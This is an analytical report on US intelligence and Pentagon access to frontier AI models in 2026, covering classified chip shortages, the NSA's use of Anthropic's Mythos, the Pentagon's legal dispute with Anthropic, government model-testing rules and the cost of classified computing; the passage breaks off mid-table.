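Agencies could avoid the shortage by doing some of their work on unclassified networks, which use the same commercial data centres as the public. Former intelligence officials told the Times that this could expose classified information.

Someone could paste a secret document into a commercial model by mistake. Questions can also reveal a secret, even if they contain no secret information. Suppose an analyst asks a commercial model for the depth of a particular harbour, the tides there in the second week of June, and the weight its main bridge can carry. All the answers are public, but anyone who saw the three questions together might guess that the United States was planning a landing.

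The AI company's staff might see the questions that government users send to its models, and so might any foreign spies who have broken into its systems. A promise not to train future models on the questions doesn't remove this risk, because the company may still keep a record of them. A government cloud such as the one behind GenAI.mil gives better protection, but the Pentagon has approved it only for unclassified data.

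An agency can disguise its interest by asking about more than it needs. It could have a model summarise reports on every harbour in a region, then copy the summaries to its classified network and read only the one it wants. This takes much more computing, but commercial capacity is easier to get. The disguise works less well for an AI agent, which chooses each step based on what it has just found, so its sequence of searches may reveal what it is looking for.

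Agencies can use commercial models for low-risk work, such as translating foreign newspapers or writing ordinary software. By 2023, the CIA had built a chatbot for searching public information, according to Quartz. Agencies can also do much of their early testing on public or invented material, which partly answers the Times' point that the shortage kept them from testing new models. But they can't find overlooked messages in secret intercepts this way, because the model has to read the intercepts.

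Even for safe tasks, the government's unclassified tools may be worse than the public's. One anonymous official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems, though this was an estimate, not a test result. The official blamed missing features rather than slow machines: users of GenAI.mil couldn't build agents, connect the tool to other software or use it in their email.

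## What spy agencies and armed forces could run, and what they did instead

The NSA got around part of the shortage by keeping Anthropic's Mythos, a model that older chips could run. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, let the agency keep using it even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That designation formally finds that a supplier endangers national security and restricts government purchases from it. Officials said Wiles made the decision because of the chip shortage, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The rest of the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models with those of its competitors.

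### How the NSA came to use Mythos

Anthropic released the first version of Mythos in April 2026 to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model too good at breaking into computers for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and agencies early access so that they could repair flaws in their software before attackers found them. Anthropic named only 12 of these organisations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April, citing one source, that the NSA was among the unnamed ones.

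Two days later Axios reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, did not have Mythos. CISA is not part of the Pentagon, so the Pentagon's ban was not the obstacle. The Trump administration had spent the previous year cutting CISA's capacity, but Axios could not tell whether the cuts were why CISA had been slower to get access.

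These dates suggest that the NSA didn't use Mythos just to get around the chip shortage. It was already using Mythos a month before the Times article, and valued it for finding security flaws. Officials would probably have fought to keep it even if the NSA had had plenty of Grace Blackwells. The shortage strengthened their case because the agency couldn't simply switch to the newest ChatGPT.

Anthropic's lack of computing power also affected who could use Mythos. The White House rejected its plan to give the model to about 70 more companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials feared misuse, but some, including the AI adviser David Sacks, also believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. The concern about capacity makes most sense if officials were thinking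 of users who shared Anthropic's ordinary machines, because extra commercial customers could not have slowed a copy running on an isolated government network. Anthropic later expanded the programme to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after weeks of work with the government and others.

### The planned contract

By late May Anthropic and the government were completing a classified contract that would let the NSA keep using the company's models. It left out the phrase "any lawful use", which the Pentagon had demanded and Anthropic had refused. It also barred the NSA from using the model on Americans' data. The White House wanted other AI companies to sign similar contracts.

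White House officials did not think intelligence agencies needed the Pentagon's phrase. The law already bars the NSA and the CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States and limits what they may collect on Americans abroad, so the agencies gave up little by accepting the restriction.

How much the contract limits the NSA depends on its wording, which is secret. A foreigner's intercepted messages can include exchanges with Americans. If the contract's restrictions cover all of these exchanges, the NSA would have to filter intercepts before Mythos could read them. If they cover only deliberate searches for Americans, analysts would notice little difference.

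OpenAI had dealt with the same concern by leaving the NSA out. It announced its Pentagon agreement on 28 February 2026, and two days later added language forbidding domestic surveillance of Americans. In the same update, OpenAI said the Pentagon had assured it that the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies would not use its services without a new agreement. Intelligence officials hoped that the Anthropic contract would lead to a contract with OpenAI.

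### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

Mythos became a public controversy in June. At a Senate hearing on the 11th, Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd. An anonymous official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, which KIRO 7 published as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together and that it had found some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them as quickly.

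The day after the hearing, the Commerce Department issued its export-control order, and Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 for everyone. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported, citing two anonymous people, that some NSA analysts then learned they would lose access. One of the two said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. An American official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams, which attack government networks to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

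The NSA had the same chips after the order as before it, so hardware does not explain the loss. It is unclear where the agency had been running Mythos 5. If analysts used Anthropic's ordinary service, the company's shutdown would have cut them off directly. If the NSA had a copy on an isolated network, Anthropic could not have reached it, and the agency would have had to stop using it for legal reasons.

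More than 100 cyber security experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without a good reason. They also wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If so, the NSA could in principle have used another model. But it had fewer to choose from on its classified networks than many of the signatories, who worked with a range of commercial and open models.

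Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that by 1 July Anthropic was about to restore both suspended models.

In August the NSA still had permission to use Anthropic's products, according to the New York Times article *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. One recently departed official said giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks.

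The NSA did not want to depend on Anthropic alone. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in late August that it wanted access to all the models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency was also working closely with the leading AI companies, according to Defense One (2026).

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In a January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he wanted the Pentagon to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into all AI contracts within 180 days, which brought the department into conflict with Anthropic.

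Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued over these terms by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official. A court later released the emails, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concluded that the dispute was about safeguards, not access. Anthropic already had ties to the military before this. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drew on records that The Intercept had sued to obtain and described an "intimate relationship" between the armed forces and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

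The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In April, Axios reported that a California judge had suspended one while an appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the other. Anthropic could therefore keep working with civilian agencies but could not take part in new Pentagon contracts.

The final rulings also differed. In August the California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which Open Magazine's *The Claude War* called a First Amendment victory. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to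 rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling was still in force in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Anthropic continued to sell to the government during the case. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in October that the company had announced a new agreement giving the American government a discount (*Anthropic расширила сотрудничество с правительством США*, 2026).

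Even inside the Pentagon, the ban was incomplete. In mid-July the Air Force told many large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing all their business with the department. Within a month, the contractors learned they could ignore the instruction for the time being. They had built Anthropic's models into their own products, so the Pentagon couldn't remove the models just by ending its own contract with Anthropic.

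### What the armed forces used instead

In May 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements admitting several other companies to its classified networks, and all of them accepted "any lawful use". That phrase does not necessarily remove every limit. OpenAI's February agreement allows "all lawful purposes", yet OpenAI says its technology may not direct autonomous weapons or carry out mass domestic surveillance. To enforce this, it relies on existing law, its own safety software and keeping its models in the cloud. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore wanted similar limits but differed mainly over how to secure them.

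Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and he expected to finish the move that month. He said that users of Maven, the targeting system, had newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them "a lot better than Anthropic". They found Grok, xAI's model, "way faster than both", according to Vincent. The court case gave Michael a reason to praise the replacements, and he didn't explain whether the 90% referred to programs, users, requests or something else.

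New models reached the Pentagon at very different speeds. An anonymous official told the Times in August that the department had put a version of Google's Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release. Hegseth's target was 30 days. But ChatGPT took nearly nine months to join Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI website. If the four-day installation was also on GenAI.mil, the difference suggests that admitting a new supplier takes far longer than updating an existing supplier's model.

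GenAI.mil has changed how some offices work. One official told Vincent that staff had to run finished work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office, because they needed practice. The official who complained to Vincent about being unable to build agents may not have spoken for everyone, because in July members of the GenAI.mil task force had taught Pacific Fleet sailors to build them.

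### What the switch implies about the shortage

Michael's account seems to conflict with the Times report. The Times reported that in May the newest ChatGPT models needed chips that the classified networks lacked, but Michael said Maven users had newer versions of ChatGPT by September. He did not mention chips, but he said Maven had switched "months" before September, and Grace Blackwell racks take nearly half a year to make and install. Nvidia therefore could not have built racks in response to the May report in time for Maven to use them. Maven's new models must have run on machines that the cloud companies already owned or had on order.

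Those machines may have been older ones. GPT-5.2 ran partly on Hopper chips when OpenAI released it in December 2025, and Maven's users could reasonably have called it "newer" if they were comparing it with an earlier ChatGPT. The Times, by contrast, was writing about the newest versions.

Another possibility is that a cloud company had some Grace Blackwells on a network that Maven could use, while the CIA and the NSA had too few on their separate networks. OpenAI may also have adapted a recent model to older chips, although neither the company nor the Pentagon has announced this. Grok's speed doesn't show which chips it runs on, since a model may be fast because it is small, has few users or runs on better chips.

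Whichever explanation is right, the switch is evidence against the broadest claims about the shortage. The armed forces lost their only frontier supplier on classified networks and replaced it with at least two others in about half a year, which required a reasonable amount of classified computing capacity. But Michael gave no figures for how many people could use the new models at once or how long they waited for answers. The Pentagon may have had enough machines for Maven's users but not enough to give every staff member an AI agent, which was closer to what its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, had worried about in May.

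### Why each group lacked a model

The cases of lost access to AI had different causes, and more chips would have solved few of them. Press accounts often treat these cases as a single problem.

| Users | What they lacked | Main obstacle | Would Grace Blackwell racks have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, May 2026 | The newest ChatGPT on classified networks | Hardware | Possibly, with an accredited building and a contract |
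| NSA, from March 2026 | ChatGPT for classified work | Contract scope, then hardware too | No |
| Most of the Pentagon, from early 2026 | Anthropic's models | Legal dispute | No |
| Parts of the NSA, June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Export-control order | No |
| Some GenAI.mil users, September 2026 | Agents, links to other software, AI in their email | Missing software features | No |

The CIA is the best example of a hardware shortage, but even its case is uncertain, because it is not part of the Pentagon and would presumably need its own contract for ChatGPT. The Times did not report whether it had one.

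Counting cases can also understate the importance of chips. The hardware problem affected several agencies and the most capable versions of the most widely used AI product, while the NSA analysts who lost Mythos 5 were without it for less than three weeks. Some of the obstacles may be connected. An agent uses far more computing power than a person typing questions, so a department short of capacity would have a reason to offer agents to only a few people. The official who complained to Vincent did not give this explanation.

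### How scarce chips strengthen a supplier

Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any company's model might fall behind. President Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11, had already directed agencies to use several suppliers.

Contracts with several developers are of little use if an agency's machines can run only one developer's model. Suppose an agency has 20 Hopper servers and contracts with three developers. The first developer's model runs on Hopper, the second has prepared its model only for Blackwell, and the third uses chips that the agency has never installed. The agency can use only the first developer's model. If that developer raises its price or insists on a restriction, the agency must accept, do without, or wait many months for different machines.

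The NSA was close to this position in May. It could run Mythos but not the newest ChatGPT, and Anthropic was getting terms that the Pentagon had refused to give it. The chip shortage probably improved the company's bargaining position, but other factors also mattered. The spy agencies thought the restriction on Americans' data would hardly limit their work, and the NSA wanted Mythos for abilities it considered hard to replace.

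In NSPM-11, Trump also tried to limit what suppliers can do once an agency depends on them. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces rely on, or stop them from using it. A company also may not make major changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval, according to the White House's published text.

Anthropic has denied that it has any "kill switch" for its models in classified settings. This is plausible for a model on an isolated network, because the company has no connection to it. But a supplier can still put pressure on an agency by refusing to provide the next version or by no longer sending engineers to repair faults. An agency that can run several models could move its work to another one. If its chips suit only one supplier's models, it would be left with a model that fell further behind every few months.

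OpenAI's agreement may also conflict with this policy. The company keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. The government could satisfy Trump's rule on changes by approving each update in advance. But if OpenAI can block a use that the Pentagon considers lawful, it arguably has the power to "prevent use" that Trump wanted to rule out. The Washington court's reasoning about Anthropic could also apply to OpenAI, since any developer that can alter its model after delivery has some influence over it.

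Trump told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that these policies will become requirements in government contracts. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing or critical missions, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

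The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but officials could decide that this rule covers it. The NSA would then need an exception to keep Mythos. A year might be long enough to install new racks in a finished hall and bring in a second company's model. It would probably be too short if the agency also had to build the hall, so a shortage of secure buildings could lead to repeated renewals of the exception, which the memorandum does not rule out.

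These rules would not have prevented the NSA from losing Mythos 5. Trump aimed them at companies and foreign adversaries, but his own Commerce Department caused the loss a week after he signed the memorandum.

Suppliers can reduce an agency's dependence by supporting more kinds of hardware. Nextgov/FCW's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that AWS had begun offering Claude at customers' own facilities, though it was unclear whether federal agencies could buy the service. The service would give an agency another place to run Claude, but the agency would still depend on Anthropic for the model.

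### Testing new models before release

The government also needs suitable machines to test frontier models. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack. The agencies use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to show the government a new model up to 30 days before they give it to other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

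Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected that only part of this was voluntary. A company can refuse to hand over its model early, he wrote, but it can't refuse the label or see the test behind it. Breaking Defense noted that the government might not tell developers the results.

The Commerce Department already had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release and had signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) described a dispute between the spy agencies and the Commerce Department over who should test models, and reported that the White House seemed to favour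 the spy agencies. In late June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings (Budd 2026).

Giving more of this work to the NSA makes the shortage of classified hardware matter more. Testers can send public or invented material to a model in the developer's own data centre. But a secret test might contain an unpublished software flaw or a copy of part of a classified network, and the developer's staff could see it there. To keep the test secret, the NSA would have to run the model on a classified network. It would need suitable chips there, and it would have to install the model quickly enough to finish testing within 30 days.

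Tests of AI agents can use a great deal of computing power. If testers gave a model 200 hacking tasks and ten attempts at each, with 5 million tokens per attempt, the tests would use 10 billion tokens. At the speeds SemiAnalysis measured for the large open-weight model Kimi K3, 64 of Nvidia's older H200 chips would need about 26 days. Eight accelerators in a GB300 rack, counting only their share of the rack's output, could finish in about 29 hours. Better software for the H200s would narrow the gap, but an agency with only older machines could use up most of the 30 days on a single round of tests.

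Testers short of computing power can make fewer attempts, but this makes them more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company once in ten tries. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, testers have an 81% chance of missing that ability in two attempts and a 35% chance in ten.

An agency can avoid some of these problems by reserving chips for testing. The National Reconnaissance Office, which operates America's spy satellites, has built a group of GPUs called the Ultra Dense Environment to test AI models, according to its director, Chris Scolese (Defense Daily, *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*). A small group like this can be enough for testing because it doesn't have to serve thousands of analysts at once.

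Some government testing went ahead despite the shortage. CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos in April, and intelligence agencies tried it on their own secure systems soon afterwards. The Times reported that agencies had trouble "testing or using" the newest ChatGPT, but this is evidence only of a problem with testing on classified networks.

In August the administration told leading developers that it would review new models for their ability to help make biological weapons or break into classified systems and nuclear communications. It exempted open-weight models. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) also reported that the voluntary tests excluded them. An executive at a company that had heard the details told the Times that the exemption made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous.

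The exemption matters more for timing than for access. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, the NSA can download it and test it on a classified network without anyone's permission, provided it has enough chips, but by then attackers can download it too.

It is hard to judge how well the new system works. Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that in November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

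## Money and construction to close the gap

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration was raising money for classified computing. It had approved a secret request for $9 billion, which only Congress could grant, and it was redirecting $800 million that Congress had already granted for other purposes. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the $9 billion was for both chips and the buildings to house them. It is not publicly known how the money would be split between the two, which agencies would share it, or how many years it would have to last.

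The $9 billion chip request is large by the standards of American intelligence. It equals about 11% of the request for the entire national intelligence programme in fiscal year 2026, which was $81.9 billion according to *DNI Releases FY 2026 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2025), a notice from ODNI, the office that oversees the spy agencies.

The $800 million could move faster because reprogramming needs no new law. Officials still have to notify the congressional committees that oversee the money, and for large Pentagon transfers they normally wait for the committees to agree. Every transfer also takes money from something else, and in 2026 the armed forces had little to spare. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) describes how the war with Iran drained the Pentagon's operating accounts, so the Navy was cutting training exercises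 and flight hours months before the end of the fiscal year.

It is unclear whether the transfer was completed. In July the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, mentioned a request to Congress to reprogram $4.3 billion, most of it for Army personnel and operations (*War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request*, 2026). The $800 million may have been part of the rest, or officials may have sent a separate classified request.

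### The request in Congress

Congress normally acts on such a request twice. An authorisation act permits a programme and sets an amount for it, and an appropriations act supplies the money. The spy agencies have their own authorisation act, but most of their money comes through the defence appropriations act. If Congress authorised the $9 billion but never appropriated it, the agencies could not spend it.

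The authorisation is further along. The Senate Intelligence Committee passed its bill by 14 votes to 3 on 21 May, the day before the Times published its report, according to *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. The House committee passed its own bill in a closed session in July. That bill would give the spy agencies a chief AI officer, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The committee also promised significantly more money for frontier models but gave no figure.

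By December, congressional leaders had added the intelligence bill to the annual defence authorisation. The 8 December text of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes the intelligence act as one of its nine divisions. A section on a joint explanatory statement suggests that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on the wording, but the bill did not yet have a number. The contents also list a study of the Pentagon's semiconductor needs.

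The public would learn little about the $9 billion from the passage of this bill. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* explains that Congress put the amounts for the 2026 act in a classified Schedule of Authorizations, which has the status of law. If the 2027 act works the same way, any amount for Grace Blackwell racks will be in its classified schedule.

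Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October, but the Senate's defence appropriations bill was still a draft on 19 November, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. The agencies were presumably relying on stopgap funding. Stopgap laws usually continue the previous year's spending and forbid new programmes, so they could delay a new data centre even if nobody in Congress opposes it.

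The draft would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* highlights munitions, missile defence, ships, aircraft and drones in its summary. Such highlights would not normally include secret intelligence programmes, so their absence is not evidence that senators rejected the chip request.

The administration may also have put the request in its emergency budget. On 24 June it asked Congress for $87.6 billion on top of the 2026 budget, mainly citing the Iran war. The Office of Management and Budget's *Letter to the Honorable Mike Johnson* (2026) lists $12.1 billion for "other classified programs" and $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", and does not mention AI chips. CSIS assumed that only about $1 billion of the classified line was for the war. That would leave about $11.1 billion for other classified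 purchases and intelligence work, enough to cover the $9 billion.

The amount and date fit, but they are weak evidence. Secret aircraft and satellites can also cost billions, and CSIS says its division of the money involved some guesswork. No official has publicly connected the two requests.

Lackey complained in July that the emergency budget had no dedicated money for the AI software that the president's June directives called for. He works for Onebrief, which sells such software to the armed forces, and he acknowledges that interest. Software and classified computing are bought separately, so his complaint does not show that the budget also lacked money for chips.

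For part of its 2027 defence plans, the administration had counted on about $350 billion from a separate reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Senior Republican appropriators were already discouraging the idea in June. In November, with two months left in the majority, Senate Republicans still had not worked out how to pass one, according to Political Wire's *Republicans Reckon with Iran War Funding Quagmire* (2026), which quoted Semafor. The Senate's appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of what the administration had wanted as one-time spending into their ordinary bill. It is unknown whether that included any of the $9 billion.

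The public record therefore does not show whether Congress has approved the $9 billion. The relevant budgets are classified, so Congress could have granted all, part or none of it without an announcement.

### The computing roadmap

In section 4(b) of his June memorandum, NSPM-11, President Trump also gave his science adviser and budget director 90 days to write a roadmap that would ensure "adequate access to advanced computing resources" for everyone doing national security work. They were to work with the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA. The roadmap, due on 3 September 2026, should cover new high-security AI facilities and a "test range" where agencies can try AI on national security tasks, according to the text published by the White House.

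The White House does not appear to have published a roadmap, but officials may still have met the deadline, because Trump did not tell them to publish it. He mentioned a review "prior to publication" for two other documents in the same memorandum, a security strategy and a set of testing methods, but not for the roadmap in Section 4(b). He also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, due on the same day as the roadmap, and a list of planned secret data centres would be natural to classify.

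The White House wrote its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) to satisfy a requirement in the CHIPS and Science Act. The strategy came out in August, within the 90 days allowed for the roadmap Trump ordered in June, but officials do not present it as that roadmap.

Congress had already given the Pentagon a similar assignment. The defence authorisation act for 2025 required a roadmap for high-performance computing, and Congress amended the requirement a year later to address data centres on military bases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Trump's version is broader because it includes the spy agencies and the Energy Department, but it provides no money. The new facilities are "subject to the availability of appropriations", so they depend on the same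 slow process in Congress as the $9 billion.

### Capacity announced for government

Companies have announced far more computing for the government than they have shown to be running.

| Project | Date | Size | Intended work | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's government expansion | November 2025 | Up to $50 billion, nearly 1.3 gigawatts | Unclassified to top secret | Construction due to start in 2026 |
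| Oracle's Blackwell service | March 2026 | Not given | Government cloud regions | Planned |
| CoreWeave and Leidos | July 2026 | Not given | Intelligence and defence, inside SCIFs | Planned |
| Amazon and Nvidia's federal sites | August 2026 | 100,000 accelerators | Secret and above | Planned |
| Equinox and Solstice, Argonne National Laboratory | October 2025 | 10,000 and 100,000 Blackwell accelerators | Scientific research | Equinox due in the first half of 2026 |
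| Venado, Los Alamos National Laboratory | April 2024 | 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips | Research and nuclear security | Running |
| Mission, Los Alamos National Laboratory | October 2025 | Not given | Classified nuclear weapons work | Due in late 2027 |
| Naval Postgraduate School | 2026 | One GB300 rack | Research and teaching | Unveiled |

Amazon announced the largest plan six months before the Times reported the shortage, so it had expected the demand. It said it would spread the 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, but not how much each would get. GovCloud handles unclassified work, so only part of the $50 billion will support classified work.

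The August agreement with Nvidia is more specific. The companies promised 100,000 accelerators on secure Amazon infrastructure for work at Impact Level 6 (secret) and above (Edwards (2026), in *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). They also announced a plan to add two million Nvidia accelerators to Amazon's cloud in 2027 and 2028, using Blackwell Ultra, the version in GB300 racks, and the newer Rubin and Rubin Ultra. The accelerators for the federal sites would equal 5% of that number. This supports the view that chip supply is not the main obstacle for a government that buys through Amazon, although chips promised for 2027 or 2028 did not help agencies in 2026.

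These figures may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The 100,000 accelerators may be part of the $50 billion expansion, and the spy agencies might spend much of their $9 billion renting them.

Amazon also offered the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits in June, Defense One reported. The credits, which work like vouchers for Amazon's services, help an agency whose budget is late, but they do not add server racks to secure data centers.

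Oracle's commitment is weaker. In March it said that Nvidia's B300 chips "will be available" in its government cloud regions, subject to "service readiness and regional infrastructure availability" (Guerra 2026, *Oracle Expands AI Infrastructure Options for U.S. Government Customers*). It gave no date or quantity and didn't say whether these regions include its classified ones. B300 servers outperformed a GB200 rack in SemiAnalysis's test of Kimi K3, so Oracle's service could be a good substitute if developers supported it.

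CoreWeave and Leidos have not said how large their plan is either. CoreWeave has a commercial reason to seek government work because, as Constantin points out, a few giant customers provide most of its business. That makes the plan more credible as a long-term intention but gives little indication of when the first racks will arrive.

The Energy Department's machines have the clearest public record. Venado, at Los Alamos in New Mexico, uses Grace Hopper superchips, the generation before Grace Blackwell. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its "o-series" reasoning models there for scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, and Los Alamos planned to move the machine to a classified network. OpenAI was willing to support Hopper chips at a secure government site only a year before its newest models reportedly needed Blackwell. This fits the earlier explanation that the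 obstacle in 2026 was mostly a lack of software for older chips.

Venado would not have solved the CIA's problem, however, because the laboratories need it for their own work and a CIA analyst can't simply send intercepts to another department's classified network. Mission, Venado's larger neighbour, is due in late 2027 and will use Nvidia's Rubin chips. Argonne's two machines will have plenty of Blackwells, but the Energy Department intends them for scientific research.

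Nvidia donated the GB300 rack at the Naval Postgraduate School, a graduate university for officers in Monterey, California. It is probably the government's most visible one. Its 72 accelerators can hold a frontier-sized model, and officers can use it to learn to operate the hardware, but it is tiny compared with the rest of the list.

None of the announcements from Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave reports a Grace Blackwell rack in service on a classified network. Some racks may be in service anyway, since intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep their hardware secret.

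### What $9 billion would buy

Amazon's plan works out at about $38 billion per gigawatt of data centre, if it spends the full $50 billion on 1.3 gigawatts. In August 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors that a gigawatt cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia.

The estimate below allows 150 kilowatts for each NVL72 rack, including cooling and other equipment.

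| Cost per gigawatt | Power for $9 billion | Racks | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| $38 billion | 234 megawatts | 1,560 | 112,000 |
| $50 billion | 180 megawatts | 1,200 | 86,000 |
| $60 billion | 150 megawatts | 1,000 | 72,000 |

The result could be too high or too low. Amazon can use its own Trainium chips for some of its capacity, which may be why its cost is lower. Secure buildings cost more than ordinary ones, and several small sites cost more than one big one. On the other hand, an agency that already has a suitable hall could spend nearly all its money on racks. At Huang's figure of $35 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's share, $9 billion would then buy about 1,700 racks.

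Even at the low estimate, the spy agencies' $9 billion would buy enough racks for a large AI data centre, but the biggest commercial site is several times larger. One GB200 rack has the peak 8-bit speed of 180 H100s, so 1,000 to 1,560 racks would match 180,000 to 280,000 H100s. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei's Horinger site with SpaceX's Colossus 2 implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million H100s, so the agencies' racks would have roughly a sixth to a quarter of its computing power.

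It would also buy far more computing capacity than the agencies needed just to try the newest models. The Pentagon's AI agents were handling about 10,300 tokens a second in May 2026. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for the open-weight model Kimi K3 on GB300 racks, 72,000 accelerators could produce more than 50,000 times as many. Even if the accelerators ran real work at a hundredth of that speed, they could handle over 500 times the Pentagon's load.

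The agencies' own use is secret and may be much heavier, because reading every intercepted message with a frontier model would take enormous capacity. They also need separate machines for each isolated network. Still, the comparison suggests that the White House was planning for a large expansion in AI use as well as fixing that spring's shortage.

The $800 million looks better suited to relieving the immediate shortage. At the same costs, it would buy about 90 to 140 racks, or 6,400 to 10,000 accelerators, enough to install several frontier models on each of several classified networks and serve a large number of analysts. If officials completed the transfer and Amazon had a powered, accredited data hall ready, this money could have ended the worst of the shortage without waiting for the $9 billion.

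### Buying, leasing or renting when chips change every year

By the time the government has bought and installed the chips it requested, Nvidia may already be selling the next generation. If Congress approved the $9 billion in January 2027, the purchase could take up to six months, and manufacture and installation nearly six more. The racks would be ready around the end of 2027, when Rubin will have been on sale for more than a year. Officials asked for the money with Grace Blackwell in mind, but they might do better to spend much of it on Rubin.

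An agency that buys its racks pays nearly the whole cost at the start and can then use them for as long as they work, which is cheap if it keeps them busy. In mid-March 2026 a B200 cost about $5.04 an hour to rent commercially, or $44,000 for a year of constant use. At that price $9 billion would rent about 204,000 accelerators for one year, or 51,000 for four. The same money would buy 72,000 to 112,000, so buying would pay off after roughly two to three years. Electricity hardly changes the result, since 150 megawatts at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour would cost about $105 million a year. This estimate is only a guide, because it leaves out staff and repairs, and renting from a classified cloud would cost more than the commercial price.

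The owner bears the risk that the chips will become obsolete. Old accelerators can stay useful for years, as the high rental price of the H100 in spring 2026 showed. But commercial customers renting H100s could choose models that ran well on them, while a spy agency that wants a particular company's newest model has less choice. If a developer prepares its 2028 models only for Rubin, an agency that owns Blackwells will again lack the chips to run the newest models, as it did in May 2026.

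Spreading the purchases over several years reduces this risk. Suppose an agency has enough money for 3,000 accelerators, and each year's chips are 1.6 times as fast as the previous year's for the same price.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
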